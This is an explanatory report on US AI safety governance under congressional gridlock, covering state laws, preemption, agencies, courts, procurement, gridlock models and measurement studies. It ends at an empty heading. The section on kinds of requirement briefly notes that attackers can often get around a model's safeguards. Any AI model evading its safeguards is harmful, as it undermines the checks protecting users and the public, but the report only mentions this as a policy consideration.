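# Where AI safety rules get made when national legislatures are gridlocked

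## The venues, and what counts as a durable and competent safety requirement

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. A handful of companies train them. Laws that single out these companies as "frontier developers" define them by the computing power they use, their revenue, or both. A safety requirement is a legally enforceable duty on a frontier developer that aims to reduce severe harm from its models, such as a cyberattack that runs with little human control or help with building a biological weapon.

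A national legislature is the most obvious source of safety requirements, but it may be gridlocked, meaning that it fails to act on an issue even when the issue is high on its agenda. State legislatures, executive agencies, courts and government purchasing offices can still impose requirements of their own. A venue is any body with the power to impose a requirement. Venues differ a good deal in how long their rules last and in how well they understand the technology.

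As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI safety. Congress had stalled on AI regulation by June (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). After the November elections, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard as a possibility for the next Congress. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted frontier AI laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares.

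### How a federal bill becomes law, and where it stops

A bill in Congress starts in the House of Representatives or the Senate and goes first to a committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, picks which bills get a hearing or a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A bill the chair doesn't pick usually fails without a recorded vote.

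In the House, majority party leaders decide which of the surviving bills reach the floor, and a simple majority can then pass them fairly quickly. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions. Opponents can filibuster a bill by prolonging debate, or threatening to, until supporters give up. To overcome a filibuster, 16 senators sign a motion for cloture, and two session days later three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 of its 100 members, must vote for it. Up to 30 more hours of debate follow, and then the bill needs only a simple majority. In practice, 41 senators can hold up a bill that 59 support. Supporters may also have to find 60 votes twice, because opponents can filibuster both the motion to take up the bill and the bill itself.

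Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which it rarely gets. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress. The current one ends in early January 2027, when any bill it has not passed lapses.

The Senate can get around the 60-vote threshold through budget reconciliation bills, which need only a simple majority. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how one such bill in 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation until Congress removed it. The episode also suggests that gridlock protects whatever law already exists, so it obstructs a federal statute that would cancel state safety laws as much as it obstructs a federal safety statute.

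### Where the other venues get their power

State legislatures can pass AI safety laws without permission from Congress because they hold what the Supreme Court calls the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. A state law applies to companies that do business in the state, but it may also affect what they do elsewhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard, which would let three large states shape national practice.

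The main federal threat to a state law is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, as in nuclear safety, or when state law conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

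A president cannot preempt state law by executive order, so President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws displaced none of them, as Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. The order directed federal officials to look for other means, including lawsuits. One ground for such suits is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine judges infer from Congress's power over interstate trade. Since a 2023 Supreme Court decision about pork production, challenges under this doctrine generally fail unless a state has deliberately favoured its own businesses. Opponents of state AI laws prefer a 1970 test that lets courts strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Bullock thinks the frontier safety laws would probably survive either test.

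A federal agency has only the power that a statute gives it. Where Congress has delegated authority to make rules, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), answers them and issues a final rule. A valid rule is as binding on companies as a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) lists technical expertise among the chief reasons for delegating, and it also describes several ways a rule can be undone. The agency can repeal it through the same procedure. A court can vacate it if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. Congress can overturn it through a fast-track procedure or bar the agency from spending money to enforce it. An agency without delegated authority over AI models can test them or publish guidance, but it depends on developers' cooperation. For example,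 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models through agreements with the companies.

Courts review the rules of every other venue and also make law themselves through the common law, which judges build up case by case. It includes the rules on when a careless company must pay for the harm it causes. A judgment binds the parties to the case, and a higher court's reasoning guides later cases. Judges can act only when someone sues, usually after an injury. The US Chamber of Commerce has argued that case-by-case decisions are badly suited to setting nationwide standards, while the legal scholar Thomas McGarity values them because no agency can foresee every harmful thing a business might do. Legislatures can override common law by statute, and federal rules can displace it. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that a federal car-safety scheme preempted state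 injury claims even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them.

Purchasing offices have leverage because the government is a customer. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set policies that promote "economy" and "efficiency" in federal buying, and presidents have used it to attach social and economic conditions to contracts. These conditions bind only companies that want the government's business, but that can be a large group. The Congressional Research Service's 2012 report *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* put federal contract spending at $541.1 billion in fiscal year 2010 and estimated that about 22 percent of US workers had employers subject to such conditions. A later president can withdraw a condition alone, and Congress can forbid one by statute. Courts long deferred to presidents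 here but have become less willing to do so. In August 2022, a federal appeals court found that President Biden had likely exceeded his authority under the 1949 act by requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. *Contracting by Executive Order*, from the law firm Wiley, discusses the ruling.

### The kinds of safety requirement

Governments have mostly chosen from a few kinds of requirement. CSIS compared nine frontier AI policy frameworks, including six US state bills and the European Union's code of practice, and found that all nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe harms the company considers, how it assesses them and what it does to reduce them. An official with no technical training can check that the document exists, but judging its quality is harder. There is reason to worry about the quality of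 existing frameworks. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, a group that assesses companies' risk management, in which the best of the companies with published frameworks scored 34 percent.

Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Deadlines range from 24 hours, where someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury, to 15 days. Defining an incident beforehand and interpreting the reports afterwards both require technical judgement. Security standards cover how developers protect a model's weights, the numerical parameters of the trained system, from theft. Computer security is an older discipline than AI safety, so inspectors have more established practice to rely on.

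In an outside audit, a third party makes the judgement. The auditor may check only whether the company followed its own framework, or may examine the model directly, which takes more skill and access. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that drafted the risk-mitigation part of the European code, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". But CSIS warns that duties and penalties for evaluators could discourage the independent researchers who do much of this work.

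Testing before release requires still more, because someone must decide which dangerous capabilities to measure, how to measure them, and what result should cause concern. Even a reassuring result does not settle whether a model is safe, since skilled attackers can often get around its safeguards. Limits on release require the most, because they forbid developers to deploy a model whose risk is too high, and someone must decide what level is too high. New York's legislators removed such a limit from their bill before it became law. In April 2026, Anthropic decided to offer its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. No authority could have compelled Anthropic to do this.

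State legislators have tended to keep the disclosure duties and drop the rest. CSIS attributes much of this to opposition from industry. The American Enterprise Institute defends disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both accounts may be right, and in either case developers still make most of the technical judgements.

### Two tests, and a conflict between them

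A requirement is durable if it can survive a change of government, a court challenge, an overriding federal law and a change in the technology. It is technically competent if the body that sets it can check its terms and if it can be revised as models change. Both are matters of degree, and both apply to statutes, agency rules, court judgments and contract clauses.

| Test | Condition | What to look for |
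|---|---|---|
| Durable | Change of government | How many people must agree to repeal it, and whether one official can do so alone |
| Durable | Court challenge | A clear legal basis, and how courts have treated similar rules |
| Durable | Overriding federal law | Whether Congress or an agency could preempt it, and has the votes or authority |
| Durable | Change in technology | Whether it still reaches the dangerous models when training methods and costs change |
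| Competent | Checkable terms | Whether two inspectors with the same records would reach the same finding |
| Competent | A body able to check | Qualified staff, access to models, and power to demand records |
| Competent | Open to revision | Who can change the technical terms, and how quickly |

The tests can conflict, and the computing threshold is the clearest case. Many frontier AI laws and bills apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total. The number comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already begun using the number, and once in a statute it remains until a legislature votes to change it.

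A fixed compute threshold can start to cover ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and it may miss dangerous ones as training gets more efficient. Critics raised both objections to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts, and Newsom's veto message repeated the second. Outsiders also cannot easily check which models exceed the threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, according to CSIS, and Mythos was not among them. Epoch AI works from estimates, so Mythos may be missing either because data was lacking or because its training run was smaller.

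The alternative is to let an official adjust the scope. The European AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. That keeps the rule current but makes it depend on who runs the office. An early draft of SB 53, the law that California eventually passed, took a middle course by letting the attorney general propose covering smaller developers but requiring a further statute to bring them in. Legislators dropped the provision.

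### What the evidence can show

California enacted the first state frontier AI law in September 2025, so there is almost no direct record of how such requirements hold up. Most of the evidence comes from other fields or from reasoning about institutions.

Researchers study gridlock with formal models and with counts of bills and laws. A formal model describes legislators' preferences and voting rules mathematically and works out which policies can change. Its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions, and it cannot establish what senators want on AI. Counts measure how much a legislature produces but do little to explain why, and the results depend heavily on which issues the researcher decides needed action.

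Researchers who study policy diffusion, in which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it, often use event-history analysis. This statistical method estimates the chance that an event, such as the passage of a law, will happen in each period. It can show that states tend to follow their neighbours or political allies, but it has trouble distinguishing imitation from a shared response to the same news or lobbyists. Three frontier AI laws are also far too few to analyse this way. Survival studies apply similar methods to the time until a rule is repealed. They measure durability directly, but a rule may last because nobody enforces it.

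The text of a law shows what it requires and of whom, but not whether anyone complies. Court and agency records are better evidence of what happens in practice, though they contain little about confidential settlements and informal conversations. The best evidence of a rule's effects is usually a natural experiment, which compares companies that were subject to the rule with companies that weren't, as if chance had decided which were. This can isolate the rule's effect on those companies, but whether the result applies to a few very large AI developers is a matter of judgement that statistics can't settle. Case comparisons, such as of Britain and Canada with the United States, can trace how a bill stalled and where the decision went next, but there are so few countries, and they differ in so many ways, that these comparisons seldom show which difference mattered.

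## Models of legislative stalemate and what they predict

Formal models of gridlock start from the voting thresholds a bill must clear and work out which existing policies no bill can change. The best known is political scientist Keith Krehbiel's pivotal politics model. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996), he showed that supermajority rules produce gridlock under almost all conditions, whether or not one party controls both Congress and the presidency. *Pivotal Politics* adds that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, and rarely the one that completes a simple majority. This is also why the coalitions that pass laws tend to be large and bipartisan.

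### A chamber of 100 senators

The model places every member on a single line according to the policy they want, and places the existing policy, or status quo, on the same line. Members vote for a bill if it is closer to their own position than the status quo is. Parties matter only through the positions their members hold.

Suppose Congress were a single chamber of 100 senators, one at each position from 1 to 100. Senator 1 wants the strictest regulation and senator 100 the loosest. The president is at position 80. A bill needs 60 votes to end a filibuster and 67 to override a veto.

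If the status quo is at 45 and a bill would loosen it to 50, the 53 senators at 48 and above are closer to the bill. A majority therefore supports it, but it falls seven votes short of ending a filibuster. In general, senators 1 to 41 can together block any loosening of a policy at 41 or above. Senator 41 is the filibuster pivot, the member whose vote decides whether a filibuster succeeds.

Now take a status quo at 65 and a bill that would tighten it to 56. The 60 senators at 60 and below support the bill, just enough to end a filibuster. The president prefers 65 and vetoes it, and the supporters are seven votes short of an override. If existing policy is at 67 or below, senators 67 to 100 can sustain a veto of any tightening, so senator 67 is the veto pivot. The range from 41 to 67 is the gridlock interval. Any existing policy in this range stays in place because, for each alternative that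 a majority might support, someone with a blocking vote prefers the existing policy.

Policies outside the interval can move, though often not as far as the majority would like. If the status quo is 35, a bill at 50 gets 58 votes and fails, but a bill at 46 gets exactly 60 and the president signs it. If the status quo is 21, senator 41 would accept anything short of 61, so the majority can pass its bill at 50. The more extreme the old policy, the larger the change Congress can make. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list dramatic policy swings among the model's main predictions.

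Brady and Volden's *Revolving Gridlock* builds on Krehbiel's model and applies it to the federal minimum wage. The wage reached $3.35 an hour in 1981 and stayed there for the rest of the decade. Liberal senators could filibuster a cut, and President Reagan could veto an increase. Inflation reduced what $3.35 would buy until the wage fell outside the gridlock interval. Brady and Volden place the veto pivot in 1989 at $4.00. A senator there would prefer any wage between $3.35 and $4.65 to the existing one, so they predicted a new wage of $4.00 to $4.65. Gridlock on the issue ended under a Republican president, which party control alone would not lead one to expect.

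### When the president changes

If a president at 20 replaces the president at 80, the interval then runs from 34 to 60. The new president vetoes attempts to loosen policy, and senators 1 to 34 can sustain those vetoes. Senators 60 to 100 can filibuster attempts to tighten policy.

| Existing policy | President at 80 (interval 41 to 67) | President at 20 (interval 34 to 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Congress can loosen it as far as 46 | No bill can change it |
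| 45 | No bill can change it | No bill can change it |
| 65 | No bill can change it | Congress can tighten it as far as 56 |

The election makes it possible to change policies at positions 61 to 67 but blocks changes to those from 34 to 40. Policies from 41 to 60 cannot be changed under either president. This is why Brady and Volden argue that a new party in the White House is not enough to end gridlock. A congressional election can matter more because it moves the pivots.

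The real Congress has two chambers. The House has no filibuster, so its interval runs only from the middle member to the veto pivot. Brady and Volden set each end of the overall interval by whichever chamber is more restrictive. A president who is more moderate than the veto pivot also narrows the interval, because a bill's supporters can then win a signature more easily than an override.

### Veto players, and the discretion they leave to others

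The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a more general theory that applies to parliaments as well as presidential systems. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president. Britain normally has one, the governing party. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences diverge, but an extra veto player makes no difference if its position lies between those of the existing ones. In the chamber above, giving a veto to someone at 50 would leave the gridlock interval unchanged, while giving one to someone at 95 would extend it a long way.

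Tsebelis also predicts that courts and agencies gain discretion when veto players are numerous and far apart. A court that interprets a statute has to worry that the legislature will rewrite it, but if the veto players cannot agree on a rewrite, the court's reading stands. Tsebelis explains the US Supreme Court's decisions on school desegregation and reproductive rights this way. The European Court of Justice issued its most important decisions while European legislation required every member government's consent, and a study by Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett found that it became less activist after governments introduced qualified majority voting. That fits the theory, although one change in one court could have other causes. Cooter and Ginsburg made a similar argument in 1996, as *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* recounts, and measured the chance of legislative repeal partly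 by the number of vetoes a bill must clear.

The same line of senators shows how much room an agency has. Suppose the president is at 80 and an agency with the necessary legal authority sets a rule at 45. A majority of senators would prefer 50, but they cannot end a filibuster, so the rule stands. Any rule from 41 to 67 would stand. An agency that prefers 30 does best to choose 41, because Congress could replace a rule at 30 with a law at 50. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan developed this kind of model around 1990, in which Congress, its committees, the president and the courts can all respond to an agency. Committees can give an agency more room. According to Wikisum's *Ferejohn and Shipan*, which summarises a 1989 chapter, an agency may not fear new legislation if it knows that the responsible committee is sympathetic. Committee members may still criticise the agency in public to warn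 it that the full chamber is losing patience.

William Howell applied similar reasoning to presidents who act alone, most fully in *Power without Persuasion* (2003). The president at 80 can use an executive order to loosen policy as far as 67, because Congress will be one vote short of the 67 votes it needs to reverse the order over a veto. If the president went to 70, senator 67 would join an override. A successor at 20 can move policy to 34 on the first day in office, a swing of 33 points without any senator changing position.

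This reasoning assumes that the agency or president has legal authority to act, which is an important assumption for AI. A gridlocked Congress cannot easily overrule an agency, but it also cannot give binding powers to one that lacks them, such as CAISI. Tsebelis notes that when multiple veto players do agree on a law, they have reason to write detailed procedures into it to limit in advance what officials can do.

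Foster (2020) argues in *Anticipating unilateralism* that if members of Congress expect the president to act, they should compare a bill with the president's likely order instead of with the old policy. The standard gridlock interval then no longer explains why they fail to legislate. Foster suggests that they may willingly give up authority to avoid attacks from voters and interest groups. On this account, an AI bill could stall because many members prefer that someone else take the blame, so the stall would not show that they disagreed about AI.

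### Venue shopping

In these models the venues respond to one another, and companies and campaigners have no role. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focus on outside groups in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argue that groups that lose in one body take the issue to another where the members, rules or prevailing view of it suit them better, a practice known as venue shopping. One of their main cases is civilian nuclear power, which a sympathetic federal commission and congressional committee oversaw in the 1950s. Opponents later took the issue to the courts, other committees and state regulators, and presented nuclear power there as a danger to the public.

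Both sides of the AI debate have turned elsewhere when Congress did not pass what they wanted. Supporters of safety requirements went to state legislatures while Congress was inactive. After the 2025 moratorium failed, opponents of state AI laws went to the president, who issued the December order. Groups also try to keep a favourable venue open. In June 2026 the AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group focused on AI safety, all opposed a federal bill because it would preempt state laws, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

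Venue shopping describes how determined losers turn to another venue, but it is less useful for predicting which one they will choose or whether they will win there. The spatial models help predict whether they will win. In the chamber above, a state law that puts effective national policy at 55 is safe from a preempting statute because no bill can move a policy at 55, though the law could still be challenged in court.

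### Why Congress has not passed an AI bill

If having no federal rule counts as the loosest possible policy, at 100 on the line, the model predicts that Congress would have acted. A bill at 50 would get 74 votes, enough to overcome a filibuster and override a veto. The lack of rules should also drift further from what members want as AI systems become more capable, just as a fixed minimum wage did under inflation.

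The prediction could still hold if the status quo is inside the gridlock interval. It would be if 34 senators sincerely prefer no federal rule to any likely bill, however extreme having no rule looks to everyone else. If the largest developers follow state laws nationwide, effective policy might already be at 70, and with the president at 80, Congress could tighten it only to 65. State action may therefore weaken the demand for a federal law. These positions are illustrative, since nobody has measured where senators stand on frontier AI, and a model explains little if its positions can be adjusted to fit any outcome. Three other explanations can at least be compared with what happened in 2026.

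Preemption adds a second dimension to federal AI legislation, because Congress has to decide both how strict the federal rule is and whether state laws survive. Suppose 40 senators want a federal rule only if state laws remain, 35 want one only if it replaces state laws, and 25 want no rule. Seventy-five senators then favour some form of federal rule, but neither version can get 60 votes.

Something like this happened in the House in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it the same day. Its co-chair Ted Lieu told Roll Call that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency but that the draft lacked the necessary consensus. The Republican majority leader,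 Steve Scalise, supported preemption.

A second dimension can also make a deal possible, because each side can give way on the issue it cares about less. Senate negotiators were attempting such a trade in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026), their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with preemption of state AI laws. Preemption convincingly explains why particular bills lost support, but it does not show that every possible bargain would fail.

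**Uncertainty about the technology.** Brady and Volden distinguish uncertainty about what a law will do from uncertainty about how voters will react. Both discouraged action on the minimum wage in 1988. According to some studies, an increase could eliminate up to a million jobs, and incumbents expected to do well in the coming election. The problem is more acute with AI. In 2023 the policy researcher Merve Hickok told a House committee that government lacked the expertise to manage the changes under way (Hickok and Rotenberg 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). In a November 2026 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee with the resources to help the Senate keep pace with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper 2026).

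But Brady and Volden also argue that uncertainty can speed up legislation. When the public thinks things are going badly, legislators will gamble on a major change whose effects they do not understand. Public alarm about AI was high in autumn 2026. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Yet News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that in the Senate's last week before the election, the only AI measure with a plausible chance concerned electricity costs. Uncertainty probably affects what members put in their bills, but it does not easily explain why bills with sponsors from both parties went without a vote.

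**Control of the agenda.** Krehbiel's model assumes that any bill with enough support gets a vote. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins instead argue that the majority party's leaders keep bills off the floor when most of their party opposes them. A leader at 95 who controls the schedule might accept a mild bill at 92, but would prefer no rule to a rule at 50. If amendments could move the mild bill to 50, the leader has reason to refuse any vote, and the 74 supporters of the stricter bill then cannot pass it.

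The events of September 2026 fit this explanation well. After current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly of existential risks from AI, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election. Scalise had already said in June that he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than Obernolte. However, without a vote there is no record of how many members would have supported the bill, so the leaders may have been blocking a majority or sparing their members a vote on a bill that would have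 failed anyway.

The next Congress will help to separate these explanations. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and their leaders have promised action. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). If Republican leaders were the main obstacle, AI bills should now reach the floor, where they would face the constraints in Krehbiel's model. Hickenlooper's letter put the Democrats' possible total at up to 56 Senate seats. Even with 56 votes, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto by President Trump, who in September dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. If bills reach the floor and supporters then split over state laws, that would point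 to preemption as an obstacle.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

The models predict that presidents and agencies will do more on their own where the gridlock interval is wide, which researchers can check against records from AI and other fields. A raw count of executive orders is a poor test, because many orders are routine and presidents also issue orders when they and Congress agree. A better test would compare significant actions across periods and issues, using a measure of gridlock that does not depend on how much presidents do.

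These models also predict that states will pass more laws on issues where Congress has stalled. But an alarming event can prompt state bills whether or not Congress is gridlocked, so evidence for the prediction would have to show that states are more active on stalled issues than on equally prominent ones where Congress has acted.

The models predict that executive orders will change direction when control of the White House changes, because a president can undo a predecessor's order alone. Statutes should change much less often, because a repeal has to get past the filibuster and veto pivots. Court rulings and independent agencies' rules should fall somewhere in between, since a new president can replace the people who make them only gradually. If executive orders lasted as long as statutes, the models would be missing something important, such as the burden that changing course places on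 companies and officials.

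## Counting stalemate in Congress and testing whether others fill the gap

Testing models of gridlock requires measurement, and researchers disagree about what to measure. The simplest approach is to count the important laws that each Congress passes. David Mayhew did this in *Divided We Govern* (1991), which began the modern study of gridlock. As Binder (2015) recounts in *The Dysfunctional Congress*, Mayhew combined journalists' judgements of each session's work with policy specialists' later verdicts. He then compared unified government, in which one party holds the presidency and both chambers, with divided government. Divided government rose from 14 percent of the time between 1897 and 1954 to two-thirds between 1955 and 1990, and many scholars blamed it for inaction. Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many major laws under divided government as under unified government.

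A count of laws doesn't reflect how many issues Congress faced. Suppose two Congresses each settle 12 major issues, but the first faces 20 and the second 40. Their counts are equal, although the first left 40 percent of its agenda undone and the second 70 percent. Counts also become harder to compare when Congress packs many measures into a single bill, as it has done more often since the late 1980s.

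### A denominator from newspaper editorials

*Polarized We Govern?* (Binder, 2014) measures gridlock as the percentage of salient agenda issues on which Congress and the president did not act before a two-year Congress ended. Binder drew the agenda from unsigned *New York Times* editorials and counted an issue as salient if the paper ran at least four on it during that Congress. She used news coverage and congressional documents to establish whether Congress and the president had acted on each issue.

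The score rose unevenly between 1947 and 2012. Congress was most productive in the mid-1960s, under Lyndon Johnson. It was least productive in 1999–2000 and 2011–12, when it left almost three-quarters of salient issues unresolved (71 percent in 2011–12).

A crisis can lower the score sharply. In 2001–02 Congress deadlocked on only 34 percent of salient issues, or about 12 of 35. Eight of the 35 arose from the September 11 attacks, and Congress acted on all eight. Without them the score would have been about 12 out of 27, or 44 percent. Congress also moved quickly to rescue the banks in 2008, but it did not tighten gun laws after the 2012 Newtown school shooting.

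Binder's score probably understates recent stalemate because it counts weak responses as action, including a highway bill that lasted two years instead of the usual six. It may overstate stalemate in other ways. Newspaper editors tend to write about problems they want the government to address, and blocking a bill counts as a failure even when senators sincerely think the bill would do harm. Unresolved issues also return to the agendas of later Congresses, so part of the upward trend may be a growing backlog.

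Across the 33 Congresses in the series, deadlock was more common when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed more. Deadlock was also more common under divided government, but the estimate fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = .07, one-tailed). In 2003–04, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, yet 60 percent of salient issues went unresolved, compared with an average of 40 percent under unified government. If Binder leaves out that one Congress, the effect of divided government becomes significant, so the result is fragile.

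Mayhew's later work moved towards Binder's position. In 2011 he tracked presidents' proposals, which gave him a denominator, and found that unified government improved their chances of passing. The political scientist Benjamin Schneer, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns?*, described a count of significant laws since 1789 that showed about three fewer per Congress under divided government. The effect is probably real but modest, so divided government is a poor substitute for a direct measure of gridlock, though most studies of whether other institutions fill the gap use it.

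### Presidents and agencies under divided government

The political scientist William Howell, who modelled how far presidents can move policy alone, found that they issue fewer executive orders under divided government. Fang-Yi Chiou and Lawrence Rothenberg found the same in 2017. They combined 19 ratings from newspapers, law reviews and histories to identify the important orders issued from 1947 to 2002. Both findings count against the idea that presidents simply step in when Congress opposes them.

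Later researchers widened the evidence. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, extended the count of executive orders back to 1905. Kaufman and Rogowski (2023), in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, collected 33,921 presidential directives of all kinds. For agencies, Yackee and Yackee (2009) studied 21,000 federal rules, while Boushey and McGrath (2015), in *The Gift of Gridlock*, studied more than 150,000 rules from state agencies. Their results conflict:

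| Activity | Years | Divided compared with unified government | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | 1905–1944 | 55% more | Bolton and Thrower |
| Executive orders | 1945–2013 | 10% fewer | Bolton and Thrower |
| Significant executive orders | 1946–2020 | About 5% fewer, not statistically distinguishable from no change | Kaufman and Rogowski |
| Significant memoranda and other less visible directives | 1946–2020 | About 48% more | Kaufman and Rogowski |
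| All significant presidential directives | 1946–2020 | About 25% more | Kaufman and Rogowski |
| Federal agency rules | 1983–2005 | Fewer | Yackee and Yackee |
| State agency rules, proposed | 1994–2010 | 8% more | Boushey and McGrath |
| State agency rules, adopted | 1994–2010 | 6% more | Boushey and McGrath |

Bolton and Thrower explain the reversal after 1944 by the growth of Congress's own resources. Committee staff numbered just over 300 in 1914 and exceed 3,000 today. A Congress with few staff has to write vague laws, which leave a hostile president room to act, while more staff allow it to write detailed laws and check how the president carries them out. The explanation is plausible, but the early estimate rests on little evidence. Before 1945, the only years of divided government in the data were the last two under each of Taft, Wilson and Hoover. The model compares each president's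 divided years with the same president's unified years, so the 55 percent figure comes from those three presidencies, one of which ended in the aftermath of a world war and another during a depression.

For the period since 1945, the findings depend on which documents researchers count. A president can often use a memorandum, a written instruction to agencies, to achieve the same result as an executive order. The law requires publication of executive orders but not of memoranda, which also get less press coverage. Kaufman and Rogowski found that executive orders and proclamations made up more than 90 percent of significant directives before 1980 and about 55 percent since. Under divided government, presidents were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to choose one of these visible forms. This substitution can explain the earlier findings of restraint. The overall increase in directives under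 divided government appeared in nearly all 64 versions of their model and was clearest for the most important directives. They identified those with software trained mainly on Chiou and Rothenberg's ratings of executive orders, so the scores for other kinds of document are less certain.

None of these comparisons separates a Congress that opposes the president from one that cannot act. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) argue in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* that an opposed legislature restrains an executive only if it can retaliate, which is harder when the parties are polarised and the majority is thin. Their argument is closer to what the spatial models predict, and it describes recent Congresses well.

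The two studies of agencies disagree more directly. One possible reason is that agencies write many of their rules to carry out new statutes, so they have less to do when Congress passes fewer laws. Boushey and McGrath looked for this pattern in the states, but the number of bills a legislature enacted made no detectable difference to the number of rules. Agencies were most active when different parties controlled the two legislative chambers, proposing 14 percent more rules than under unified government, presumably because some elected body was always likely to prefer a new rule to the old policy. Where the legislature could veto or suspend rules, the increase in proposals was only about a third as large as elsewhere, and the number of adopted rules did not increase.

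The federal result also rests on few years of unified government. Between 1983 and 2005, one party held the presidency and both chambers only in 1993–94, for a few months in 2001, and from 2003. Those years may differ from the rest for many reasons. Even so, the federal pattern may be the better guide to AI. State agencies usually have broad existing powers to write rules, but no federal agency has a general statutory power over frontier models that it could use more boldly while Congress is gridlocked.

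### State laws since the 1970s

State legislatures have become more important policymakers. Grumbach (2018), in *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, followed 135 state policies in 16 areas from 1970 to 2014 and scored each state's policies in each area from conservative to liberal. The gap between the most liberal and most conservative states was at least a third wider in the 2010s than in the 1970s and 1980s. Party control also came to matter much more. In every area except education and criminal justice, Democratic and Republican states differed more in what they enacted after 2000 than before.

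Grumbach suggests that gridlock in Washington contributed by encouraging venue shopping, since activists and businesses can be more confident that a new federal law won't undo what they win in the states. But the study measures party control and state policy, not how gridlocked Congress was on each subject. Other changes could have produced the same pattern. National interest groups now supply state legislators with model bills, the groups have become more partisan, and voters may have sorted themselves into like-minded states.

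Health policy fits especially poorly with the idea that states fill a gap left by Congress. States diverged on it partly because Congress acted. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states federal money to expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and some accepted while others refused. Federal legislation can therefore increase state activity as well as replace it.

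Studies that follow governments over time all face a version of this problem. Polarisation and national lobbying have grown alongside congressional deadlock since the 1970s, so deadlock and state activity would rise together even if neither caused the other. Cause and effect may also run in reverse. Foster argues that members of Congress leave a subject alone because they expect the president to deal with it. Researchers also see only the orders presidents issue, not the ones they consider and drop. Kaufman and Rogowski therefore say their design does not permit strong causal claims.

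A more convincing test would match Binder's record of which issues stalled in Congress to Grumbach's 16 policy areas, to see whether states did more on the stalled issues than on others in the same years. For now, there is fairly good evidence that presidents become more active when national politics is divided, but the evidence is mixed for agencies and only suggestive for states.

### The record on AI from 2023 to 2026

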